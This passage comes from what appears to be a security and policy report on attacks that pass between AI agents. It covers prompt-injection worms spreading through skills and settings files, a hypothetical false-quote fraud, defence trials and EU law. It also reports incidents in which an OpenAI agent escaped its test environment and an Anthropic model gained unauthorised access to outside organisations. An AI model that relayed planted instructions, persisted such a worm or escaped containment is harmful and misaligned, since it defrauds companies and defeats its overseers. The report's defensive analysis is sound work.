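A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. A company with complete SBOMs could have found out within minutes which of its programs contained the malicious XZ Utils. But an SBOM helps only after somebody has discovered the problem, and only if the problem is in a component. X_TRADER, the program that led to 3CX's compromise, was not a component of the 3CX app, so the app's SBOM could have been accurate without mentioning it. X_TRADER's maker, Trading Technologies, told Zero Day that it had never supplied 3CX and had no relationship with the company (*Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*).

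Code signing certifies only that the holder of a private key signed a particular file and that nobody has altered the file since. The publisher signs a hash of the file with the key, and anyone can then check the signature. The check cannot detect changes made before signing, so it did not protect SolarWinds' customers. It also failed with XZ Utils, because the attacker signed the files.

A build attestation is a signed record of the source code and system used to build a piece of software. It might have helped against the XZ Utils backdoor, because the backdoor's trigger existed only in the release files. The public repository held other parts of the backdoor, disguised as test data, which Larhzu describes as harmless without the trigger. A release built directly from that repository would have lacked the trigger, and a customer who required an attestation that the release was built this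 way would have rejected Jia Tan's files.

Attestations have limits of their own, which the 2026 wave of the npm worm exposed. SLSA (2026), the body behind a widely used standard for attestations, describes how the attackers compromised TanStack, a set of code libraries on npm:

1. The attacker proposed a code change on GitHub, and a badly configured job ran the attacker's code with the repository's permissions.
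2. That code put tampered files into the build cache, the same kind of shared store that was open to attack at Cline.
3. The project's release job loaded the files. The attacker's code then took the job's credential from memory and used it to publish the malicious packages.

The packages carried valid attestations that named the correct repository, build system and release job. Several reports said the packages had met Level 3 of the SLSA standard, but SLSA disputes this. npm's attestations reach Level 2, which requires an authenticated record from a hosted build system. Level 3 also requires the system to isolate builds from one another and keep signing secrets out of their reach, which would have blocked this route. SLSA is defending its own standard, but its argument is easy to check against the published requirements. It also concedes that no rule applied to the attestations afterwards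 could have protected the customer, because "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended". The best clue was that both release jobs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, which customers' tools do not normally check.

### A genuine supplier with a false quote

Suppose the supplier and the buyer in the earlier example use all of these methods. The SBOM for the quoting agent lists its model, its software framework and its connections to other systems, and every entry is genuine. The signatures are valid, and the attestations trace each program to the right source code. The supplier signs its agent card and every quote. The buyer's software checks all of this and finds nothing wrong, and the purchasing agent still pays €180,000 into the attacker's account.

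None of the checks malfunctioned. The attacker's ticket would not change the agent's SBOM, because a customer's ticket is not a component of the agent. Like the TanStack packages, the quote has an accurate record of where it came from but contents that its producer never intended.

SLSA's remedy, isolation, only partly applies here. A build system can work while preventing builds from interfering with one another, but a quoting agent can't do its job without reading customers' tickets. The supplier could still prevent tickets from altering the bank details by having ordinary software fill in the account number from a fixed record. That would protect the account number, but the attacker could still try to change the price or the delivery address.

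Component checks are more useful when agents pass files to one another. Each version of a skill has its own hash, so a company can approve one version, block others and search its systems for a known poisoned copy. SBOMs designed for agents list such files alongside other software components. In the *AgentWorm* experiments, the worm spread best through skills, which suggests that including them is worthwhile.

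### The case against novelty

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy in 1988, in a short article about a compiler that overwrote a billing file. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the system's operators, and could not keep them apart. A purchasing agent that spends its employer's money on a stranger's instructions has much the same problem. Yang and colleagues argue that agents need a new kind of security, but they too describe the misuse of an agent's permissions as "confused-deputy–like".

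Stored cross-site scripting, a long-standing attack on web applications, also includes the relay. An attacker posts a comment containing program code. The website saves the comment and later sends it to another visitor, whose browser trusts the site and runs the code with that visitor's login. Each of the four steps has a counterpart in an agent-to-agent attack, with the website as the upstream agent and the browser as the downstream one. Such code can also copy itself, as the Samy worm did in 2005 when it spread across the social network MySpace through users' profiles.

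Business email fraud is closer still to the supplier example. A criminal gets into a supplier's mailbox, or imitates it, and sends the buyer an invoice with new bank details. The accounts clerk recognises the supplier, sees that the goods and the price are right, and pays. Nobody has tampered with any software, and an email sent from the supplier's real mailbox passes every check of the sender's identity. If people replaced both agents in the supplier example, the attack would hardly change from the buyer's side.

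These cases weaken Chu's argument for novelty. Chu points to three properties of attacks on agents: the harm can come from a combination of permitted actions, the attack can bypass a defence placed at one component, and the planted text can stay inactive for weeks. Chu says these have no analogue in a model that only answers one prompt at a time, which is a low standard for novelty. Older attacks also had these properties. The intruders in the Drift case used access that customers had granted, the attack on 3CX began on a home computer outside the company's defences, and the malware in the 3CX app stayed inactive for one to four weeks.

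### Dependencies chosen at run time

Yang and colleagues make a better case by pointing out that an agent, unlike a conventional program, selects many of its dependencies during the task. They call this "stochastic dependency resolution" because the agent chooses by how well a description seems to fit. An agent may even look for a software package that does not exist, because its model invented a plausible name. These names are predictable enough for an attacker to register a likely one in advance. An inventory could not have listed such a dependency beforehand because no person chose it.

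The survey also notes that conventional dependencies run in one direction, from component to product, while an agent's output can later become input for that agent or another one. An agent can therefore help poison its own sources.

This contrast is real, but the survey exaggerates it by describing conventional software components as coming from a "verified vendor". Jia Tan was known only by an online identity, and Trading Technologies did not know that its program had contributed to the 3CX breach. Older supply chains also had loops, since the npm worm used each infected developer to infect more packages. Agents can also be less open than the survey suggests. A company that restricts its purchasing agent to 20 approved suppliers knows every partner in advance, although it may not know what those partners' agents have been reading. Choosing dependencies at run time makes an old weakness much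 more common rather than creating a new one.

### Language as instruction

A stronger reason to call the attack new is that ordinary language can act as an instruction. Web developers can largely prevent stored cross-site scripting because code has an exact grammar. The site can mark a comment as plain text, and the browser will then display any code in it without running it. Language models have no equally reliable safeguard, because they sometimes ignore the role labels meant to provide one. This makes the attack different in kind from the software attacks described above, in all of which the victim's computer ran malicious code or accepted a stolen credential.

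Researchers' classifications partly reflect this. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources and sorts 284 attacks on agents into eight classes. It counts two attacks delivered through the same file as distinct if one gets a model to follow instructions and the other runs code. It also puts attacks that depend on interaction between agents in one class and attacks through reusable components, such as skills and packages, in another. The false quote would belong in the first of these classes, although it reaches the buyer through a supplier. The boundary may move with more evidence, because only four of the 98 sources came mainly from the search for attacks between agents.

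Attacks through messages between agents also differ in kind from attacks on software, because a message has no correct version to compare it with. Freund could compare the XZ Utils release with the public repository, and victims of the npm worm could return to packages from before September 16. But a quote from an agent is supposed to be different each time. Its hash can show that it arrived unchanged, but there is no reference copy to show what it should have contained.

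Both differences also apply to attacks on people. An accounts clerk has to judge from wording and context whether a message is a proper request, and has no master copy to check next month's invoice against. Attacks on agents differ from business email fraud in degree, though some of the differences are large. An agent can handle thousands of messages without flagging a suspicious pattern, and many agents share one model and its weaknesses. A salesperson who read a customer's ticket asking for a new bank account on everybody's quotes would almost certainly ask why. Still, people do fall for fraud, and this gap may narrow because newer models resist some planted text that older ones obeyed.

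The difference in how hard the attacks are to recall is also one of degree. Taking down a page that agents link to is much like removing a package from npm, but copied text has no such source to take down. Recall could not undo all the damage from earlier attacks either. Revoking Drift's tokens, for example, did not recover the stolen records.

These comparisons suggest treating false data and relayed instructions differently. The false account number is an old fraud that now targets agents instead of clerks, and finance departments already have a good defense against it. They don't pay into a new account until a person has confirmed it with the supplier through a separate channel. A relayed instruction is harder to deal with because it can call for any action the second agent can take, and a company cannot telephone a supplier about each one.

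## Tests of defences

A regulator could require companies to take six measures that could interrupt an attack between agents or limit its damage: list all handoffs, limit each agent's authority, preserve provenance, test chains of agents, keep traceable logs, and notify affected parties downstream. Limits on authority have the best evidence, from several hundred trials on working software. None of the defence studies described here tested notification between companies.

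### Listing handoffs

A company can use a list of handoffs to see which agents an outsider's text can reach and where removing one connection would help most. Matsuoka extended this by identifying "cut sets", combinations of controls that block every path to the damage. In Matsuoka's analysis, a hidden instruction can reach many agents in three ways: someone builds it into a product before release, someone plants it in agents' memory afterwards, or agents pass it to one another. Scanning a model before release does not stop anyone from planting the instruction later. In the paper's synthetic example with two classes of agent, isolation and controls on stored text reduced the combined growth factor from 1.092 to 0.381, below the outbreak threshold of 1.

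A list of agents drawn only from configuration files will probably have gaps. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to combine configuration files with logs of live runs to map the agents in an OpenClaw system. They also added recording points to the software to capture how it assembled each agent's context. A company that rents its agents from a vendor may be unable to do that.

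The list also has limited reach outside the company. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) converted the A2A 1.0 specification into a model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for attacks by participants who follow every rule. It found that each A2A agent learns the identity only of its immediate caller. A buyer can therefore list the supplier's quoting agent, but the protocol does not reveal which other agents the quoting agent consults. None of these studies compared systems with and without a list, so the main argument for keeping one is that other measures need it.

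### Limiting what an agent may do

The cheapest limit is a written caution in an agent's standing instructions. *AgentWorm* tested three, based on advice that OpenClaw users share. The first urged general care with links and outside actions. The second added that web pages, emails and other people's messages are data, not instructions. The third also told the agent never to change its own settings files because a message, web page or skill asked it to. The researchers made 180 attacks against each caution, spread over four models, with these success rates:

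| Route | No caution | General care | Data are not instructions | Protect settings files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Skill | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Copied text | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

Even with the most specific caution, more than a third of the attacks succeeded. According to the records of failed defences, the model read the caution and the worm's instructions in the same file, gave them equal weight, and followed the worm's instructions because they were more concrete. The apparent rise for skills under the second caution is six trials out of 60, so it may be due to chance.

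The researchers next tested software limits, which don't depend on the model's judgement. They restricted the shell, the tool an agent uses to run commands on its computer, to six harmless commands or switched it off. No payload ran, but the agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials, down from 79%, and passed it on in 70%, down from 76%. An OpenClaw agent edits its settings file with a different tool, which the restriction didn't cover.

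These agents had become carriers, which spread the worm without doing any visible harm. A company that saw only the blocked commands might conclude that its defence had worked, even though its agents were still infecting other agents that had wider permissions. The result also depends on the payload, because all three payloads in these trials used shell commands. *AgentWorm* also describes a design that fetches its instructions with the agent's web tool, which a shell restriction would not block.

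With a sandbox, the attack success rate was zero for every route and model. The sandbox runs all of an agent's tools in a sealed temporary environment and discards any file changes when the session ends, so the worm never reached the real settings file. The researchers did not measure how the sandbox affected the agents' usefulness, but an agent in it presumably can't keep legitimate file changes either. The sandbox also would not have protected the buyer in the supplier example, because one agent can pass a false account number to another within a session without saving a file.

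Few operators seem to use either control. In April 2026 the researchers collected the OpenClaw configuration files they could find on GitHub, of which 82 were readable. None turned on the sandbox. Three restricted commands, but none of those three was among the 14 active deployments or the 36 backups of configurations that people had run. Of the backups, 29 required a login to reach the agent, but the worm arrives in messages that a logged-in agent already accepts. The sample is small and leaves out everyone who keeps their settings private. Finding no sandbox in 14 active deployments is statistically compatible with up to about 23% of such deployments using one.

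Zha and Wang found a similar problem with ordinary permissions. A permission to send messages allows the attacker's messages as well as legitimate ones. In one framework, turning off messaging stopped their worm from spreading but left it in the infected agent. When they turned off only file writing, the worm spread but did not persist. Turning off both stopped the worm but also stopped the agent from doing its job.

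### Access control that follows the chain

Ji and colleagues tried to separate the two by checking what led to each action. Their system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which fixed rules outside the language model decide what may happen. It works in five steps:

1. Before the system runs, someone labels every tool, agent and database. The labels record whether its content is trustworthy, whether it is private, and how sensitive a tool's action is. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.
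2. While the agents work on a request, SEAgent draws a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, and adds an arrow whenever information passes between them.
3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of patterns. One pattern is a path of any length from an unverified agent to a tool with more than low sensitivity.
4. If a pattern and its labels match, the rule blocks the action, allows it or asks the user. If nothing matches, the action goes ahead.
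5. After the request, SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' contexts. A separate memory restores any earlier material that the next request needs, along with the arrows that show its origin.

On AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against one protected by SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on a second benchmark, which included poisoned databases. On a set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both when an agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The false alarms affected about 5% of the tasks that needed three or more tools.

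SEAgent's effect on usefulness is less clear. With its memory switched on, it averaged 68% correct tool calls, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent. On tasks that needed two tools, the gap was wider, at 50% compared with 74%. The rule checks took less than a hundredth of a second.

Except for the rule-check times, these figures come from tests of single agents. Ji and colleagues give one worked case of the confused deputy problem, in which an untrusted browser agent asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door and SEAgent blocked the request. They also ran a larger benchmark with several agents, but left out the labels and rules because its tools were simulated. That benchmark measured speed and task success, so the rate of false alarms among cooperating agents remains unknown.

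The result also depends on how the buyer labels the supplier's agent. If the buyer labelled it as unverified, the rule would block every payment that followed a quote. If the buyer labelled it as trusted, the false account number would pass, because the attacker's ticket is on the supplier's side and the buyer's graph doesn't include it. SEAgent can also check the details of a tool call, and a rule that allowed payments only to approved accounts would have stopped the €180,000 transfer.

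### Design lessons from the Google repairs

The Google case suggests a few simpler precautions, although the repairs made there were not a controlled test of them. Both public-facing agents posted from adk-bot, an account with collaborator status, so the software could not distinguish their comments from a project member's request. Giving each agent a separate account without that status would have stopped both attack chains at the comment.

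Credentials also need narrow permissions. The adk-bot token still had broad permissions after Google removed the two newer jobs, so another badly designed job could have exposed it again. The analysis agent only had to post comments, yet it already held secrets that separate accounts would not have protected.

The most important lesson is that no agent should be able to start a more powerful one through text alone. An agent's comment can suggest a repair, but the order to begin should come from a person or from fixed code that accepts only a short list of tasks. An outsider who deceived the first agent could then choose an unwanted task from the list, but could not write new instructions for the second agent. The drawback is that the project could no longer request arbitrary repairs in ordinary language.

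### Human approval

Human approval can stop an attack chain. The attacks on ServiceNow's Now Assist worked only where powerful tools ran without approval. But approval is hard to keep in use. *AgentWorm* cites 14 public reports of trouble with OpenClaw's approval system, including one from an operator who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and gave them up. Another user chose "always allow" for a harmless command, which also approved the shell program that ran it, and that program could run any other command.

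One operator's complaint is weak evidence, but a simple calculation supports it. At 15 seconds per decision, a reviewer can check 120 actions in half an hour. If an agent system took 5,000 actions a day, checking them all would take almost 21 hours.

The person also has to know what they are approving. Lotfi and colleagues describe how an A2A agent far down a chain can request extra credentials. The request reaches the user without naming that agent, and seems to come from the user's own. In the supplier example, a clerk who approved every payment would have seen the right supplier, goods and price. It would make more sense to ask for approval only for rare events, such as a change of bank account, and to show the old and new details together.

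### Preserving provenance

The simplest way to preserve provenance is to send it as a separate field next to the text. Jiao and colleagues had one model read web pages and record how well sourced a claim was, then gave its findings to cheaper models that could not see the pages. When the cheaper models worked from a prose briefing, they presented 76% to 96% of weakly sourced claims as established. With the record attached, none of them did so in 100 cases each, and they still accepted the well-sourced claims in all 384 trials. But each handoff contained a single claim, and nobody attacked the system. The models followed the label, so a wrong label would have misled them just as reliably.

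Information-flow control attaches such labels automatically. Software marks outside text, and anything an agent derives from it, as untrusted, then checks for the mark before a sensitive action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes several versions for single agents. One of them, CaMeL, plans its steps from the user's request alone, so text it reads later can't add any. Ji and colleagues got around it with false data. In their scenario, a homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message, and the attacker's text supplied a different ID. The agent followed the correct plan but gave the wrong person access. A false account number would exploit the same weakness.

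Newer designs follow the marks across several agents. *SafeFlow* (2026) carries them along delegated tasks and messages, and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole workflow. That would suit payments, which can usually wait a few seconds. An older pattern bars a model from using any tools once it has read untrusted data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) addresses the resulting loss of usefulness by letting a helper agent keep using tools within limits that depend on what it has read.

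Marks tend to accumulate, because anything that touches untrusted text becomes untrusted too, and eventually the agents can do very little. Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured it in a simulator in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, varying the number of agents, their connections and their tools. The layout made a large difference, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 between features of the network and the loss of usefulness. No layout prevented the loss entirely, so companies also need a safe way to remove a mark, such as phoning the supplier to confirm a new account number.

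Zha and Wang's defence stops an agent with high-risk permissions from reading a file back into its context if untrusted text has entered that file. If an agent has to read something from outside, it loses those permissions afterwards. They tested the defence on one framework, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They report that normal work continued, but they have not yet released figures for delays and give no rate of false alarms. Their definition of a high-risk action includes sending a message to another agent, so a strict setting could hinder a system that depends on handoffs.

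### What a signed agent card proves

A signature on an agent card shows who published the card and that nobody has changed it since. A2A makes signing optional, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, so many cards may be unsigned. Lotfi and colleagues assumed that everyone signs their cards and uses all the other optional safeguards. Even then, an agent could advertise skills it did not have, receive confidential data for the task, and return invented results without breaking any rule of the protocol. They propose that independent parties vouch for an agent's skills, which would make the card's claims more credible but would not guarantee how the agent behaves during a task.

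A signature also doesn't show whether a card's text is safe for a model to read. *We Have All the Cards* tested a separate check for this, called SecCard, in which a language model without tools or memory reads the card first. Two people had sorted the study's 310 public cards into 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card included the claim that its own agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tasks.

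The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 97% of the attacks that the researchers had inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged one of 60 clean ones. On unmodified public cards, it caught 25 of the 28 bad ones and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 46% of the harmless cards. Nine models detected between 26% and 92% of a set of artificial attacks, so the strength of the defence depends partly on which model is used. The check would not have helped the buyer in the supplier example, because the supplier's card was accurate.

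### Testing chains of agents

A chain test plants text with the first agent and checks what the last one does. The purchasing agent in the supplier example would have passed if tested alone, because it handled its quote correctly. In the *AgentWorm* trials, the shell restriction would have scored perfectly on a test that checked only for the payload. The researchers found the carriers only because they also checked whether each agent passed the worm on.

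Test attacks also have to adapt to the defence. Hermes Agent's skill scanner, with more than 65 rules, blocked the original worm's payloads every time but flagged nothing after the researchers rewrote them. Blocking a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can try again, at least for defences that work by recognising the attack's wording.

Researchers can also test a design before anyone builds it. The analysis by Lotfi and colleagues cost about $41 in model fees per run. It identified 16 possible flaws in A2A. Experts confirmed 11, rejected four and found one to be a duplicate. When the researchers simply asked a language model to find flaws in the specification, all nine of its suggestions were wrong.

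One of the confirmed flaws would be hard to find with a single client. A2A lets an agent continue a conversation under an identifier but does not record who owns the conversation. Another authenticated client that knows the identifier can add a task, receive answers based on the first client's data, and leave text that affects later answers. The researchers confirmed the flaw in a formal model of the protocol and removed it there by adding a rule that tied each conversation to its creator. Specific products may already have such a rule, but only a test of the running system would show whether they do.

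### Logs that an investigator can follow

Ordinary logs record that an agent made a payment, but often not which text led to it. Li and colleagues designed Agent-BOM to record that link. An SBOM lists what a system contains, and Agent-BOM also records what the components did. The record is a graph with two layers. One contains the lasting parts of the system, such as models, tools, skills and long-term memory. The other contains the inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions of a particular run. Arrows connect related items, such as a decision to the selected tool or a message to the agent that received it. Each item can also include details such as its source, permissions and whether a user confirmed it.

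An audit starts with something suspicious, such as a goal that does not match the user's request. The auditor follows the arrows back to the source, then forward to the effects, and applies a rule to decide whether the path is a violation.

The researchers tried this on four staged attacks in OpenClaw. In one, a planning agent assigned work to two others, and the attacker altered the message to one of them. That agent took on the wrong role and passed the changed task to the third agent. The audit compared the planner's original goal with the message that arrived, found the change and traced it to the third agent. It also reconstructed the other three attacks.

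This shows that the graph can hold the necessary evidence, but the researchers staged the attacks themselves and did not measure false alarms on ordinary work. Agent-BOM does not block anything, and it relies on complete records that the attacker can't alter. In the supplier example, the quote arrived exactly as the supplier's agent sent it, so comparing the sent and received versions would show no difference. An investigator would need both the supplier's graph and the buyer's to trace the account number back to the ticket.

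*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports better figures for a similar task. Its auditing tool, NeuroTaint, searches the record of a completed run for paths from an outside source to a sensitive action. In 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, it found 93.5% of the paths, and 92.1% of the paths it reported were real. The researchers built the benchmark themselves, so the figures may be lower elsewhere. Like Agent-BOM, the tool would help a company understand a payment only after it had been made.

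### Notifying other companies

Once the supplier finds the planted ticket, every buyer that received a quote needs a warning before it pays. None of the defence trials described here included a second company, so they could not measure how fast a warning would arrive, how many recipients would act on it, or how much work false warnings would cause.

A2A offers little help with this. Its tasks end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and none of these states means that the sender has since withdrawn the result. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that the protocol cannot attach obligations to the company behind an agent. Because identity is lost after one handoff, the supplier could warn its direct customers but might not know which other companies had received the account number from them.

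A projection in *AgentWorm* indirectly suggests what warnings could achieve. It assumes 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. Even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, between 37% and 58% of agents would remain infected, depending on the model, because cleaned agents could catch the worm again. When each agent had only one contact, the same clean-up rate ended the outbreak. Warnings would therefore be more useful if they identified the connection to close as well as the agent to clean.

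## What binding law requires

None of the laws described here mentions attacks that pass from one agent to another. Several still apply to parts of such an attack, because they regulate how a company secures its systems, what its software contains or how a bank handles a payment. Suppose the supplier and buyer in the earlier example, in which a false account number cost the buyer €180,000, are both in the European Union (EU). Their legal duties would depend mostly on their sectors and on who made their agents. Many pairs of companies would have had no specific duty to take any of the six measures.

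### The AI Act and ordinary business agents

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places most of its security duties on "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for uses listed in an annex, such as ranking job applicants or judging a person's creditworthiness. The annex does not list buying goods from another company. A purchasing agent is also unlikely to count as a safety component, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes from that category systems used only for non-safety purposes such as "automation or convenience". The supplier and the buyer therefore probably owe none of the high-risk duties.

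Even a high-risk agent would not have to meet the main high-risk rules yet, because the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent would count as a significant change.

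The Act's lighter duties do apply to ordinary agents. Companies that provide or use AI must support their staff's understanding of it, but since the amendment they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Providers of systems that generate text must also add a machine-readable mark showing that the output is artificially generated. Systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The mark gives some information about provenance, but the buyer would learn from it only that an AI system wrote the quote, which the buyer already knew. The buyer would not learn that the account number came from a stranger's ticket.

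Moving the supplier outside the EU would make little difference. The amended AI Act covers foreign providers and users of AI systems when the output "is used in the Union", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A quote sent by an agent in Singapore to a buyer in Lyon would probably be covered. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and markets it, or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer is the company that uses it. A supplier that builds a quoting agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

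### What the high-risk rules would require of a chain

In another example, a staffing agency runs an agent that summarises applicants' documents, and an employer runs an agent that ranks the applicants from those summaries. An applicant plants text in a CV that makes the first agent report a qualification the applicant does not have. The ranking agent is high-risk because it helps to choose whom to hire, so the high-risk rules would cover it.

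The cybersecurity rule in *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires such a system to resist outsiders who try to alter its "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, its safeguards must cover inputs designed to make the model err. The rule doesn't mention prompt injection, but planted text fits that description well. A false summary fits it less well, because the ranking agent may process the summary correctly and still put the wrong person first.

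Another paragraph of the same article covers that case better. It requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors in its environment, particularly those from interaction with people "or other systems". An upstream agent's false report is arguably such an error. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse also includes misuse from interaction with "other AI systems", so the provider's risk assessment should consider what other agents might send. These provisions cover messages between agents, but only as one of many sources of problems, and "as resilient as possible" leaves a provider much room to argue that it did enough.

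The duties along the value chain look more promising, but they apply to how a product is built. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool or service "used or integrated" in it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The duty doesn't cover tools and components released publicly under a free, open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. The July amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

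In the hiring example, the software company that sold the ranking agent is the provider, and the employer is the deployer. If the employer connected the staffing agency's agent after buying the software, the software company may never have heard of the agency and has no reason to sign anything with it. The duty would fit better if the software company had built the agency's agent into its product. It is mostly a poor fit for agents that choose partners while they run.

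A related duty applies when a company turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general office agent to rank job applicants. That company becomes the provider. The original provider must give it documentation and access for testing, and disclose "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A vendor that knew its agent often obeyed other agents would have to disclose this.

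Other parts of the Act come closer to the six requirements. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must describe how the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems, where applicable. This is the closest the Act comes to a list of handoffs, but the documentation covers the product as sold and need not include every connection a customer adds later. The system must also record events automatically, and the deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Agent-BOM connects each action with the text that led to it, but the Act does not require logs to do so.

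### Who must hear about an incident

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the reporting rules for high-risk systems. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened as soon as it establishes a probable link to its system, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days after a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

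Serious incidents include serious harm to health or property and breaches of fundamental-rights law. A manipulated ranking could qualify if it led to unlawful discrimination. The theft of €180,000 might count as serious harm to property, but nobody would have to report it under this rule because the buyer's agent isn't high-risk.

The article formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules defining high-risk systems start later, so it probably covers no systems until December 2027. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published a draft of the guidance. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft gives a deployer 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. If another law, such as the EU's rules for banks, already requires an equivalent report, the draft also limits AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights.

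These reports go to the provider and the authorities. If a high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, its provider must also inform distributors and, where relevant, deployers. The employer in the hiring example might therefore receive a warning about its ranking software, but another employer that received a false summary from the same staffing agency and used different software would not.

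Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident also may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authorities. Clearing an agent's memory to stop an attack may delete the planted text, so a company would do well to copy the memory first.

### The developers of large models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that most agents run on. These rules are stricter for models with "systemic risk", which the definition at artificialintelligenceact.eu ties to very high capabilities and to effects that can spread widely "across the value chain". Article 55, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), requires developers of these models to test them against attack and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents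 to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's published template for these reports.

Both the supplier and the buyer might use such a model, but its developer would have no duty to test the connection between them. One diverted payment is too small to be a systemic risk, but a worm that spread through thousands of companies' agents could be one. A developer testing for such attacks might reasonably include messages between agents. The Act leaves the choice of tests largely to technical standards and codes of practice.

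The two agents in a handoff could have different supervisors. Under the July amendment, the AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same company or corporate group made both the agent and its underlying model. National authorities supervise most others. If a supplier buys its agent from a model developer and the buyer builds its own on someone else's model, the supplier's agent would generally fall under the AI Office and the buyer's under a national authority.

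### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes an implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, that sets out how the Commission can obtain access to a model, appoint independent experts and run a case that may end in a fine. By early September the Commission had sent its first reported requests for information. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the recipients.

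In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the inquiries to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' report that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The European Commission said the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

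*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg mentioned a maximum fine of 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release, and *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that this exemption protects scientific freedom and innovation. If the escaped models were still in testing, the companies can argue that the incidents were exempt.

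The stronger of two arguments against applying the exemption is that Article 55 requires developers to address risks that may come from the "development" of the largest models, as well as from their sale and use. Including "development" would add little if all development before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, in which the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. However, a model that nobody has released may not yet have a "provider" with duties under Article 55. The weaker argument is that a model that breaks into another company's servers is undergoing "testing in real world conditions", which the exemption does not cover. The Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system in its intended setting, not for an accidental escape.

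The outcome will matter greatly for how laboratories contain their models, but much less for attacks between companies' agents. Neither incident involved an outside attacker who planted text, and neither is known to have depended on one agent trusting another's output. The research exemption also does not cover a company that connects a released agent to its suppliers. The inquiries may still affect such a company indirectly if the Commission obtains stronger testing of the models the company uses.

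### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's security law for products with digital elements, which include software as well as devices. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers. Most start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The reporting duty also covers products sold before the law applies in full.

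Whether the Act covers an agent depends on how the company gets it. A purchasing agent that a vendor sells for installation on the buyer's computers is a product. An agent that runs only on the vendor's servers, as an online service, generally is not. The Act does cover remote processing if the manufacturer is responsible for it and a product needs it to work, so it would cover the servers behind an installed agent. If the supplier wrote the quoting agent for itself and sells only goods, it has not put the agent on the market as a product, and the Act does not apply to the agent even though it answers every customer.

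For covered agents, the law imposes several useful measures:

- an SBOM that lists at least the top-level components
- care in choosing components from other companies
- regular security tests
- protection against unauthorised access and against tampering with data or commands
- records of relevant activity inside the product, which the user can switch off

None of these would have flagged the planted ticket by itself.

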